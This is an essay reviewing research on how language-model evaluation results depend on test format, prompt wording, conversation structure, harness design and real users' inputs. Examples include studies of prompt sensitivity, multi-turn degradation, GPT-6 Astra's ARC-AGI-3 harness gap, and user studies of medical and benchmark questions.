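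The result was not significant on the fourth task, which used trick problems. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. Small models slightly preferred the correct answers to the tempting ones, but they preferred other, odder answers to both. A small model could therefore pass the forced choice without showing any sign of having solved the problem. Reducing the demands of a test can remove an obstacle, but also the part that would have exposed a lack of ability.

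Choosing an answer is not always easier than writing one. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models wrote better answers than they chose, possibly because the researchers had deliberately made the wrong options tempting. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) observes that people's abilities to produce and to understand language are related but not identical. But researchers usually test a model as either a speaker or a listener, and often draw conclusions about its general competence without testing the other role.

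### Giving models the same preparation as people

An exchange about nested sentences illustrates Firestone's point. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets is holding are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", which is separated from it by the clause about the man. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people outperformed language models on difficult sentences with this kind of structure.

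Lampinen replied in 2023 that the comparison was unfair. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the human participants had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had seen the test sentences with no introduction. Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt to match this preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

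This undermines the conclusion that people are better at the task, but it doesn't show that the models had the competence all along, because examples in a prompt can teach a task as well as clarify what it is. The same is true of the training the human participants received, so we can't conclude much about either group unless both get similar help.

### Looking for competence inside the model

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, looked for competence in the model's internal activity. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. He, Nie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from those numbers whether the sentence was acceptable, a technique known as probing. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without post-training, on sentences in English, Chinese and German.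 Some pairs of sentences tested grammar, while others tested meaning, such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

On syntax, the average score was 97% with probing and 56.1% when the researchers asked the models which sentence was better. Scores based on sentence probabilities were in between. Post-training hardly changed the probing scores but significantly improved the answers to questions about grammar. He and colleagues interpret this as better performance with much the same competence.

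Part of the 97% could come from the classifier, not the model. A classifier can sometimes sort sentences well even when each one comes with meaningless numbers, if it can exploit quirks of the test set. He and colleagues therefore gave every sentence a random list of numbers, measured how well a classifier did with those, and reduced the probing score accordingly:

corrected score = raw score × 2 × (1 − random score)

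If the random score is 50%, the correction changes nothing. If it is 60%, a raw score of 90% falls to 72%.

The correction doesn't make the comparison with prompting fair. The classifier learned from labelled examples, whereas the models answered the questions without any, the kind of mismatch Lampinen had objected to. The two scores also use different formulas. Millière and Rathkopf warn of a further problem, which is that researchers can sometimes decode a feature from a network even though it contributes little to what the network does. The 97% is good evidence that these models register whether a sentence is grammatical. It is weaker evidence that they can act on that information, and He and colleagues go too far in suggesting that probing could serve as the ground truth about competence.

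### Too little computation, and competing mechanisms

Besides task demands, the auxiliary factors that Millière and Rathkopf describe include limits on computation. A student may fail to solve a problem in her head but solve it immediately with pen and paper. Similarly, a language model that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount of processing before its first token, and theoretical work shows that this is too little for many problems that require a sequence of steps. Writing out intermediate steps eases the limit, and some models that reason before answering do better on hard mathematics when they are allowed more tokens for reasoning.

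Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that shows the effect without any written steps. It passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, and the experimenter sets the number of passes. In one test, the model had to fill the blank in a sentence about a person who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few passes it favoured "jars", but with more passes it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the sentence stayed the same, so a failure after three or four passes would have been poor evidence that the model couldn't work out the answer.

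A network may also contain one mechanism that gets the right answer and another that interferes with it. The clearest evidence comes from very small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2. In 2022, Nanda and colleagues found that one such network learned a general method for these sums while it still held memorised answers to its training examples. The memorised answers kept spoiling its results on new sums until later training removed them. Millière thinks such cases match the linguists' distinction more closely than a badly designed test does. The obstacle is in the network, much as a memory limit is in the speaker, whereas in a badly designed test the experimenter has measured the wrong thing.

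### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Researchers can agree on a result and still disagree about whether it reveals a lack of competence. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy. In one, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to apply the same change to MNO. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ.

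Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of problem with the alphabet in a scrambled order, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, and that language models did this badly unless they could run code. On this view, the models understood the analogy but failed at the counting.

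Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. People also have to keep track of positions in the scrambled alphabet, but they can look back at it, so the extra demand may affect their performance little. A demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Counting clearly lowers performance. Lewis and Mitchell could reasonably dispute that it is separate, since a general grasp of "two places along" arguably includes applying it to any sequence.

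A useful test would be to print a number beside each letter of the scrambled alphabet. If the models still failed, difficulty with counting would no longer be a good explanation. Letting them run code is less informative about the weights because the code performs part of the task. A model with its harness may then be competent at the scrambled problems even if the model alone is not.

### The case against a separate competence

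The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models have no gap between competence and performance. People can recover from a grammatical mistake if they have more time or attention. Katzir argued that a model can't, so its behaviour "directly reflects" its competence, and its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy take his point to be that the weights and the text so far completely determine the probabilities of the next token, and that the model computes these probabilities every time, so it could not have computed better ones from the same text.

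Later evidence counts against the claim that more time is of no use. Written reasoning improves models' results on many tasks, and Geiping and colleagues' model changed its answer when it had more passes. A defender of Katzir could reply that written reasoning changes the input, so we are still only seeing the same function applied to a longer text. But Geiping and colleagues' model changed its answer while the sentence stayed the same. The reply also doesn't address the modular-addition network, where a general method and memorised answers coexisted and explained different parts of the network's behaviour. That network was tiny and trained on one task, so researchers would need to find similar interference in large language models before using it to explain everyday failures.

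Two studies of grammar tested language models differently and reached different conclusions. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked three models whether sentences were grammatical and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards answering yes. This bias lowers accuracy on ungrammatical sentences, where the correct answer is no. In 2024, Hu and colleagues built pairs of sentences from the same materials and compared the probabilities that models assigned to them. They concluded that the models agreed with human judgements on key constructions. Hu and Frank cite this as a case in which questions had hidden the models' grammatical ability.

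Both results can be correct, since a model may favour grammatical sentences and still answer questions about them unreliably. The disagreement is over which result should count as competence. Linguists usually ask people for judgements, so there is a case for testing models the same way. But a child who speaks well and can't yet answer questions about grammar does know the language.

A more general worry is that people can use the distinction to excuse any failure, since every test makes some demand besides the one it is designed for. The excuse deserves serious attention only if it leads to a prediction that could be wrong. Hu and Frank predicted which models task demands would affect most, and on one of their four tasks the data did not clearly support the prediction. Lampinen identified a difference in preparation, removed it and found that the gap closed. If a model still fails after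 evaluators have removed each suspected obstacle, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the competence.

### Why competence is not the best case

Competence is something inside a system that is supposed to explain its behaviour, whereas the best-case definition describes the behaviour itself under a list of permitted conditions. Some definitions of competence make the two sound alike because they also refer to favourable conditions. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* (2016), a paper on human and animal cognition, describes competence roughly as what one can do under amenable conditions, and Millière and Rathkopf refer to ideal conditions.

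A model can succeed in the best case without competence, for instance if the evaluator puts a table of sums in the input and the model looks up the answers. A forced-choice test between $1.50 and $3 would give credit to the small models that slightly preferred $1.50, although they preferred other answers to both.

A model can also contain a method or information that does not show in its output. The modular-addition network had a general method but still did badly on new sums while memorised answers were interfering, and no change of wording would have helped. Similarly, the information that a classifier finds in a large model might not affect the output under any conditions the evaluator permits.

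The claims also need different evidence. One reliable success under permitted conditions establishes a best-case claim. A claim about competence has to explain a pattern of successes and failures, preferably with evidence from inside the model. If an evaluator bans calculators, the best-case score may fall while the competence stays the same. Harding and Sharadin asked for this stability when they required a model's abilities to persist when the prompt changes.

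### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists who study work distinguish between maximum and typical performance, both of which are behaviour. In 1960, Lee Cronbach separated tests of what people can do at their best from measures of what they typically do. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied this distinction to performance at work in 1988. For example, a supermarket cashier's speed on a short test shows her maximum performance, while her speed over ordinary shifts shows her typical performance.

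Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, set out Sackett and colleagues' three conditions for maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. Typical performance is the average over a longer period in which people are barely aware of being assessed and nobody has told them to try their hardest. The two are ends of a scale, and situations differ in how close they are to each end.

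Sackett and colleagues thought the difference came mainly from motivation. Nearly everyone works hard during a short test, so the results mostly reflect ability. Over an ordinary week, people also differ in how hard they choose to work.

Klehe and Anderson tested this with 138 people, most of them young. Each spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer equipment on two shops' websites, a task chosen because it was easy to learn but tedious. The computers had games and almost unrestricted internet access. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left. Eight other volunteers quit early, complaining that the task was boring or exhausting.

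| Average result | Alone, before the visit | Watched | Alone, after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Efficiency of search (score) | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

While the experimenter watched, people found prices about a third faster than before the visit. They were working harder but, if anything, less efficiently. Knowledge of computers and the internet correlated with speed at 0.50 during the visit, compared with 0.33 before and 0.25 after. Time on task showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.41 during the visit, compared with 0.59 before and 0.55 after, when people were alone. Sackett and colleagues' theory predicts both patterns. It did not explain everything, because differences in search efficiency also helped explain people's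 speed after the visit.

The people who were fastest under observation were not always the fastest alone. Speed during the visit correlated 0.65 with speed before it and 0.49 with speed after it, while speeds before and after the visit correlated 0.73 with each other. This was one laboratory task with a single five-minute visit, so the exact figures may not hold for real jobs. Psychologists who pooled the available studies in 2012 also found that ability is more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance. The correlation between maximum and typical performance depended on the complexity of the task, how performance was measured and the setting.

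### What carries over to models

The most useful lesson for models is that maximum and typical performance need separate measurements. An employer who hires the fastest cashier in a five-minute test may not get the one who is fastest over a month. Similarly, the model that scores highest under carefully chosen conditions may not be the best on ordinary inputs, and only a test on ordinary inputs can show whether it is.

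The explanation is harder to transfer to language models. Klehe and Anderson could measure motivation through time on task and the number of clicks, because people choose how hard to work and get bored. A language model may refuse a request, give a short answer or use few reasoning tokens, which can look like a lack of effort. But an evaluator can often change these behaviours with an instruction or a setting, without assuming that the model has become more willing. Harding and Sharadin's distinction between attempts and successful attempts captures some of what psychologists use motivation to explain, without that assumption.

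The effect of being watched doesn't carry over straightforwardly to models either. In the price-search experiment, the experimenter's presence raised people's effort without changing the task. For a model, a sign that someone is testing it is part of the input, and it could raise the model's score, lower it or make no difference. Evaluators would have to measure the effect for each model by running the same queries with and without the sign.

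The two fields also average over different things. A cashier's typical speed is an average over her good and bad hours, and most of the variation comes from her, while a model's typical score is an average over inputs from different people, who account for much of the variation. A manager can therefore try to raise a cashier's typical speed by motivating her, but for a model it may make more sense to train its users or have the product rewrite what they type.

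## How much do results change with the input?

A model's best-case and typical-input scores can differ only if its results depend on the conditions in which it runs. Researchers measure this by keeping the model and the queries fixed and changing something else, such as the punctuation, the wording, the number of messages or the harness. They have found effects ranging from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. Crude scoring explains some of the large effects, but others persist in models from 2026.

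### Punctuation and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of a prompt. A prompt might label a text "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", and separate it from the answer with a line break or a pair of vertical bars. For each of 53 tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, they sampled ten layouts and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A search over 320 layouts with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

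The spread in scores between layouts stayed large in bigger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and in prompts with more worked examples. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another, so comparisons between models based on a single layout are unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other model led by at least two points after a switch to another layout 14% of the time.

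Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording in *State of What Art?*. They had GPT-3.5 reword the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the new versions by hand, which left roughly 175 to 240 per task. Most of the models they tested were small, and all are now obsolete. On tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Google's Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. For 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two wordings that produced largely conflicting rankings of the models.

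Mizrahi and colleagues argue that people who use a score for different purposes need different summaries of these results. Someone building a news classifier, say, will put every article into one fixed prompt, so they should look at maximum performance, the score with the best wording. A company releasing a general model should report average performance over all the wordings. For a product that handles many tasks and lets users write their own prompts, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score:

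combined = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum score of 74% and an average of 17%, which gives a combined score of about 32%. It tied for first place on the maximum, so it might be a reasonable choice for a developer with one fixed prompt, but probably not a good one if users write their own prompts.

The maximum is a best-case score over the listed wordings. The average gives every wording equal weight, so it is not quite a typical-input score. GPT-3.5 wrote the wordings, and nobody knows how often real users would choose each one.

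### How much is bad marking?

For many of these tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rigid marking makes models look more sensitive to wording than they are. When the wording of a prompt changes, a model may phrase a correct answer differently, and a marking program that looks for one exact phrase will mark it wrong.

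Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each. One benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Evaluators often make a model choose one of the listed options on such questions, as Sclar and colleagues had done. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Hua and colleagues then let the model write its own answers and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each one meant the same as the correct answer. The standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

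A conventional marking program can also give stable results if it is good enough at recognising correct answers. On a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues used one that simplifies algebra and recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

But better marking didn't remove all the variation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. People also marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those questions under all 12 wordings. Only 52% of the questions were marked the same way every time. The rest were right under some wordings and wrong under others, probably in some cases because the model was guessing. A model's average score can still be steady, because the questions it gains under a new wording offset the ones it loses. In that case, the best single wording scores barely higher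 than a typical one, but picking the best wording for each question would give a much higher score.

Hua and colleagues did not rerun the earlier experiments, so it isn't clear how much of the 76-point spread came from marking errors. Their result makes reports of large effects from harmless rewording less credible when the marking was rigid. But it applies only to rewordings that contain all the necessary information, and people often leave some of it out of their first message.

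### One request in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tests what happens when a model receives the same information a little at a time. One example is a school mathematics problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. The problem is to find how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. Laban and Hayashi split the problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the others supply the details, including the rate of melting. A model that answers before it receives the shard about melting will probably give three hours as the answer.

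GPT-4o-mini played the user. In each message, it revealed at most one shard, reworded to fit the conversation. Whenever the tested model offered an answer, a program graded it, and the conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the shards ran out. The model could therefore make several attempts, which is one advantage over receiving a single message.

There were two comparisons. In one, the model received the original instruction. In the other, it received all the shards as a list in one message, which checks whether splitting up the instruction had lost information or made it harder to follow. Laban and Hayashi used 600 instructions from six tasks and ran each condition ten times on 15 models. These are the average scores out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

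| Task | Original instruction | Shards in one list | One shard per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original instruction. When the models received the shards one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39%. Every model did worse on every task, and the strongest and weakest models lost about the same share of their scores.

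Laban and Hayashi divide this loss into two parts. For each instruction, they define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. They average both over instructions. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction. They conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

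The definitions explain some of that contrast. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either 0 or 100. On those tasks, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, and two failures are enough to lower the 10th percentile to 0. Suppose a model solves an instruction in all ten runs when it comes in one message, but in only five when it comes in pieces. Its average halves, but its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. A drop from eight successes to two would change neither aptitude nor unreliability.

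Aptitude is therefore a lenient best-case measure, since a model gets full credit for succeeding in a fifth of its attempts. It still shows that models can often succeed in at least some attempts at a split conversation. But a user who has the conversation once gets one attempt rather than ten, so the 39% drop is closer to how much worse their results would be because of the split.

Follow-up tests help to explain the drop. Restating every shard in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well short of the 93.0 it scored with the original instruction. That message contained all the information, so something earlier in the conversation must have lowered the score. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to propose full answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers after the user has supplied the missing facts.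 GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored no lower on translation, where a model can handle each new pair of sentences separately.

Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the original instructions came in a single message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when they were split across a conversation. In a conversation, a one-token difference early on can change the reply, which changes the user's next message and everything after it.

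Laban and Hayashi do not claim that their artificial conversations represent how people talk to models. They think the real losses are probably larger, because their simulated user always supplies all the information eventually and never changes its mind. But few people reveal exactly one fact per message. A smaller experiment with 31 instructions suggests that this pacing matters less than one might expect, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in two pieces.

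*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that Laban and Hayashi revealed the shards in random order, so that a user might, for example, change a variable before defining it. Laban and Hayashi say the simulated user picked whichever shard best fitted the conversation, so the order was not entirely random. It could still have been confusing, and a fairer test would keep the shards in a sensible order.

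### Do newer models still have the problem?

Laban's team later reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python code. The improvement may be even smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the drop as measured against results with the list of shards, not with the original instruction. Measured that way, the drop in the first study was about 36%.

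Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, provide an independent test that also addresses the objection about order. They split 750 questions that each require combining several facts, and arranged the clues so that later ones could refer back to earlier ones. They tested ten models, from the old Llama-3.1-8B to OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 Luna. When the models answered from memory, their average score for word overlap with the correct answer fell 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190. Confusing order therefore can't be the whole explanation. The drop is smaller than Laban and Hayashi's, but the tasks also differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the order mattered.

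Handa and Azad also tried giving the models documents from a search. Accuracy rose, but splitting the question still lowered it by 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%, while scores in the best runs stayed fairly stable. The pattern was the same in the original study. These averages combine old and new models, so they don't show how the latest ones perform.

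Further training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% in open models on school mathematics. After training with the paper's method, the models recovered 75 to 100% of the gap, and all but the smallest kept their single-message performance. When calling software tools, two of the trained models did better in split conversations than the original models had done with a single message. The paper attributes this to a strict grading program that had rejected some correct answers because of their format, which suggests that Hua and colleagues' criticism also applies to part of this benchmark.

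*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of up to 65% in a similar experiment. Training models to keep a short running summary of the conversation reduced them. These models did better than ones trained on the full history, even when both could see the full history during the test, so the problem is probably not just a shortage of information.

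Studies of longer conversations have more mixed results. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, but these were different requests, so some of the difference could be due to their difficulty. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation, including after the harness had condensed the history. GPT-5 was almost unaffected, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and several open models got worse.

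### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The largest gap among the recent comparisons is between two harnesses, with no change to the wording. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean the model solved 60% of the games.

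The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. During a game, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history (compaction) when the conversation gets too long.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, with 62.7% at "max" and 99.9% at "high". ARC Prize published results for every setting, so it is possible to compare like with like:

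| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness adds 36 points at "max" effort and 45 at "high". In the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly changes the score. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, as its 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

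OpenAI had already argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's main point.

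The 62.7% score understates what Astra can do if the task is to learn and play the games. Removing a player's reasoning after each move adds an obstacle that isn't part of the game, and Astra reached nearly 100% when its reasoning was kept. That is enough for a best-case claim as long as the permitted conditions include OpenAI's context features. ARC Prize keeps the harder condition because it wants to compare models through one simple interface, and because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope by choosing what to write down. If note-taking is part of the task, 62.7% is a fair score.

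Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which is closer to how most people run the model than the setup in which it scored 62.7%. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, already retain reasoning and use compaction. Neither score measures how often Astra succeeds for its users, because they rarely ask it to play unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize does not claim that the result makes Astra an artificial general intelligence.

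The easiest mistake to make with these numbers is to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol that the change of harness can't explain.

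### Why the best of fifty prompts looks too good

An evaluator can calculate how much luck adds to the top score in a search for the best prompt. In the earlier example, 50 prompts each have a true success rate of 50% and face 100 independent queries. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Only about one prompt in 35 will score 60% or more, but with 50 prompts there is a 76% chance that at least one of them does. In general, if p is the true success rate and n is the number of queries per prompt,

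average top score ≈ p + k √(p(1 − p) / n)

where k depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries. For 50 prompts, k is about 2.25, so the top score averages 50 + 2.25 × 5, or about 61%. An evaluator who reported this as the best case would overstate it by 11 points, since no prompt on the list does better than 50%.

The top prompt won by luck, so its score on fresh queries will average 50%. A single result could easily be 45% or 55% with 100 new queries, and will usually be between 47% and 53% with 1,000. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to use fresh queries when they pick a prompt by its maximum performance.

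They scored around 200 wordings per task on 100 queries each. Even if every wording's true rate were 50% and the errors were independent, the top score would average about 64%. The overstatement is smaller when every wording faces the same queries, because a hard query tends to be hard however it is phrased, so the errors are partly shared. Luck also can't explain a difference as large as the one between Falcon's 74% and 17%. Luck matters much more when someone has tried dozens of prompts and found a gain of eight points.

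Using more queries from the start also reduces the overstatement. In the example, raising the number from 100 to 1,000 per prompt cuts it from 11 points to fewer than 4. This kind of error can have little effect on the Astra result, because even the lowest of the six Provider Adapter scores was 96.7%.

Fresh queries give an unbiased score for the winning prompt, but that prompt may not be the best one. If one of the 50 prompts had a true rate of 60% and the rest had 50%, another prompt would outscore it by luck more than half the time. The corrected score is therefore evidence that the model can do at least that well, and a larger search might find something better. If the evaluator sees a disappointing result and picks another prompt, that prompt must be scored on new queries.

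Choosing queries by their results can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. If a model solves every query half the time, and an evaluator reruns only the ones it failed, it will solve about half of them. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), which tests ways of tidying up a conversation's history, used split instructions that GPT-5-mini had most often failed. Because that choice could exaggerate the gains, the paper also reports a test on all 107 database instructions.

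## What happens when ordinary users write the inputs?

Researchers or other models wrote the inputs in most of the experiments on wording, split conversations and harnesses. A typical-input score needs inputs from the people who use the model, and several large studies have collected them. Most of these studies score the person's final answer, so they measure what someone achieves with a model.

### Medical decisions at home

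Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine falling ill at home, choose a course of action, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student whose severe headache comes on during an evening at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

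The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios, with no participant involved, and asked them the same two questions.

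| Share of responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

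The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, which implies that the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. All the groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with 43% of answers correct overall. Having a model that could name a relevant condition more than 90% of the time therefore gave people no advantage over a search engine.

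The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and participants in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison because models and participants both had to pick one option. That gap was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

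### Where the exchange broke down

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only 66% of its conversations with participants. The success rate fell by at least another 31 percentage points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. What people told the model therefore lowered success about as much as what they did with its replies.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress.

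In two conversations about bleeding around the brain, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. That detail is medically important, so the model had some reason to answer differently, but a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention anyway. A doctor would also have asked how the headache started. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

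Participants also had trouble using the models' suggestions. The models gave an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

On the typical-input definition, the figure for GPT-4o is arguably 66%, which is how often it mentioned a relevant condition in response to what people wrote. The figure of less than 35% describes the person and the model together. But if the task is to help someone understand their illness, a correct suggestion is only a partial success when the user can't tell it apart from the wrong ones.

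### Turning benchmark questions into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made a similar comparison with 396 mathematics, physics and moral judgement questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others after talking to either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct answer, and nobody told them how to use the chatbot.

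If every worker had passed on the question and copied the reply, the conversations would have reproduced the solo test. Only 34% of the conversations came close to this, with the worker asking nearly the original question and submitting the model's answer.

Chang and colleagues found that the way they tested a model alone affected how well its score predicted what people achieved with it. Many leaderboards make a model answer with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through a calculation. Scores from this format differed from the scores of people using the model by 21 percentage points, averaged over the subjects and models. When the researchers let the model write freely and then extracted its answer, the difference fell to 10 points. So about half of the original gap came from the test format rather than from users' involvement.

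Even the better solo test predicted joint accuracy poorly on individual questions. The correlation between solo and joint accuracy was about 0.45, so the solo score accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between questions. Noise explains only some of the mismatch. Only a few people answered each question with each model, but Chang and colleagues calculate that noise alone would have left a correlation of at least 0.88.

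Some questions that GPT-4o got right in all 50 solo attempts still ended in a wrong answer from the worker. In these conversations, GPT-4o had given the correct answer only 36% of the time. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. The worker had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a number that the calculation needed. (GPT-4o also classified the conversations, so these percentages depend on its accuracy.)

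People sometimes improved on the solo score too. With GPT-4o, joint accuracy was lower than solo accuracy on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8b, it was lower on 39% and higher on 44%, partly because workers caught the weaker model's mistakes. Even on questions that a model almost always got wrong alone, some workers reached the correct answer, and in nearly half of those conversations the model had supplied it. A model can therefore do better than its solo score from one standard prompt, even when the people writing the other prompts are not experts.

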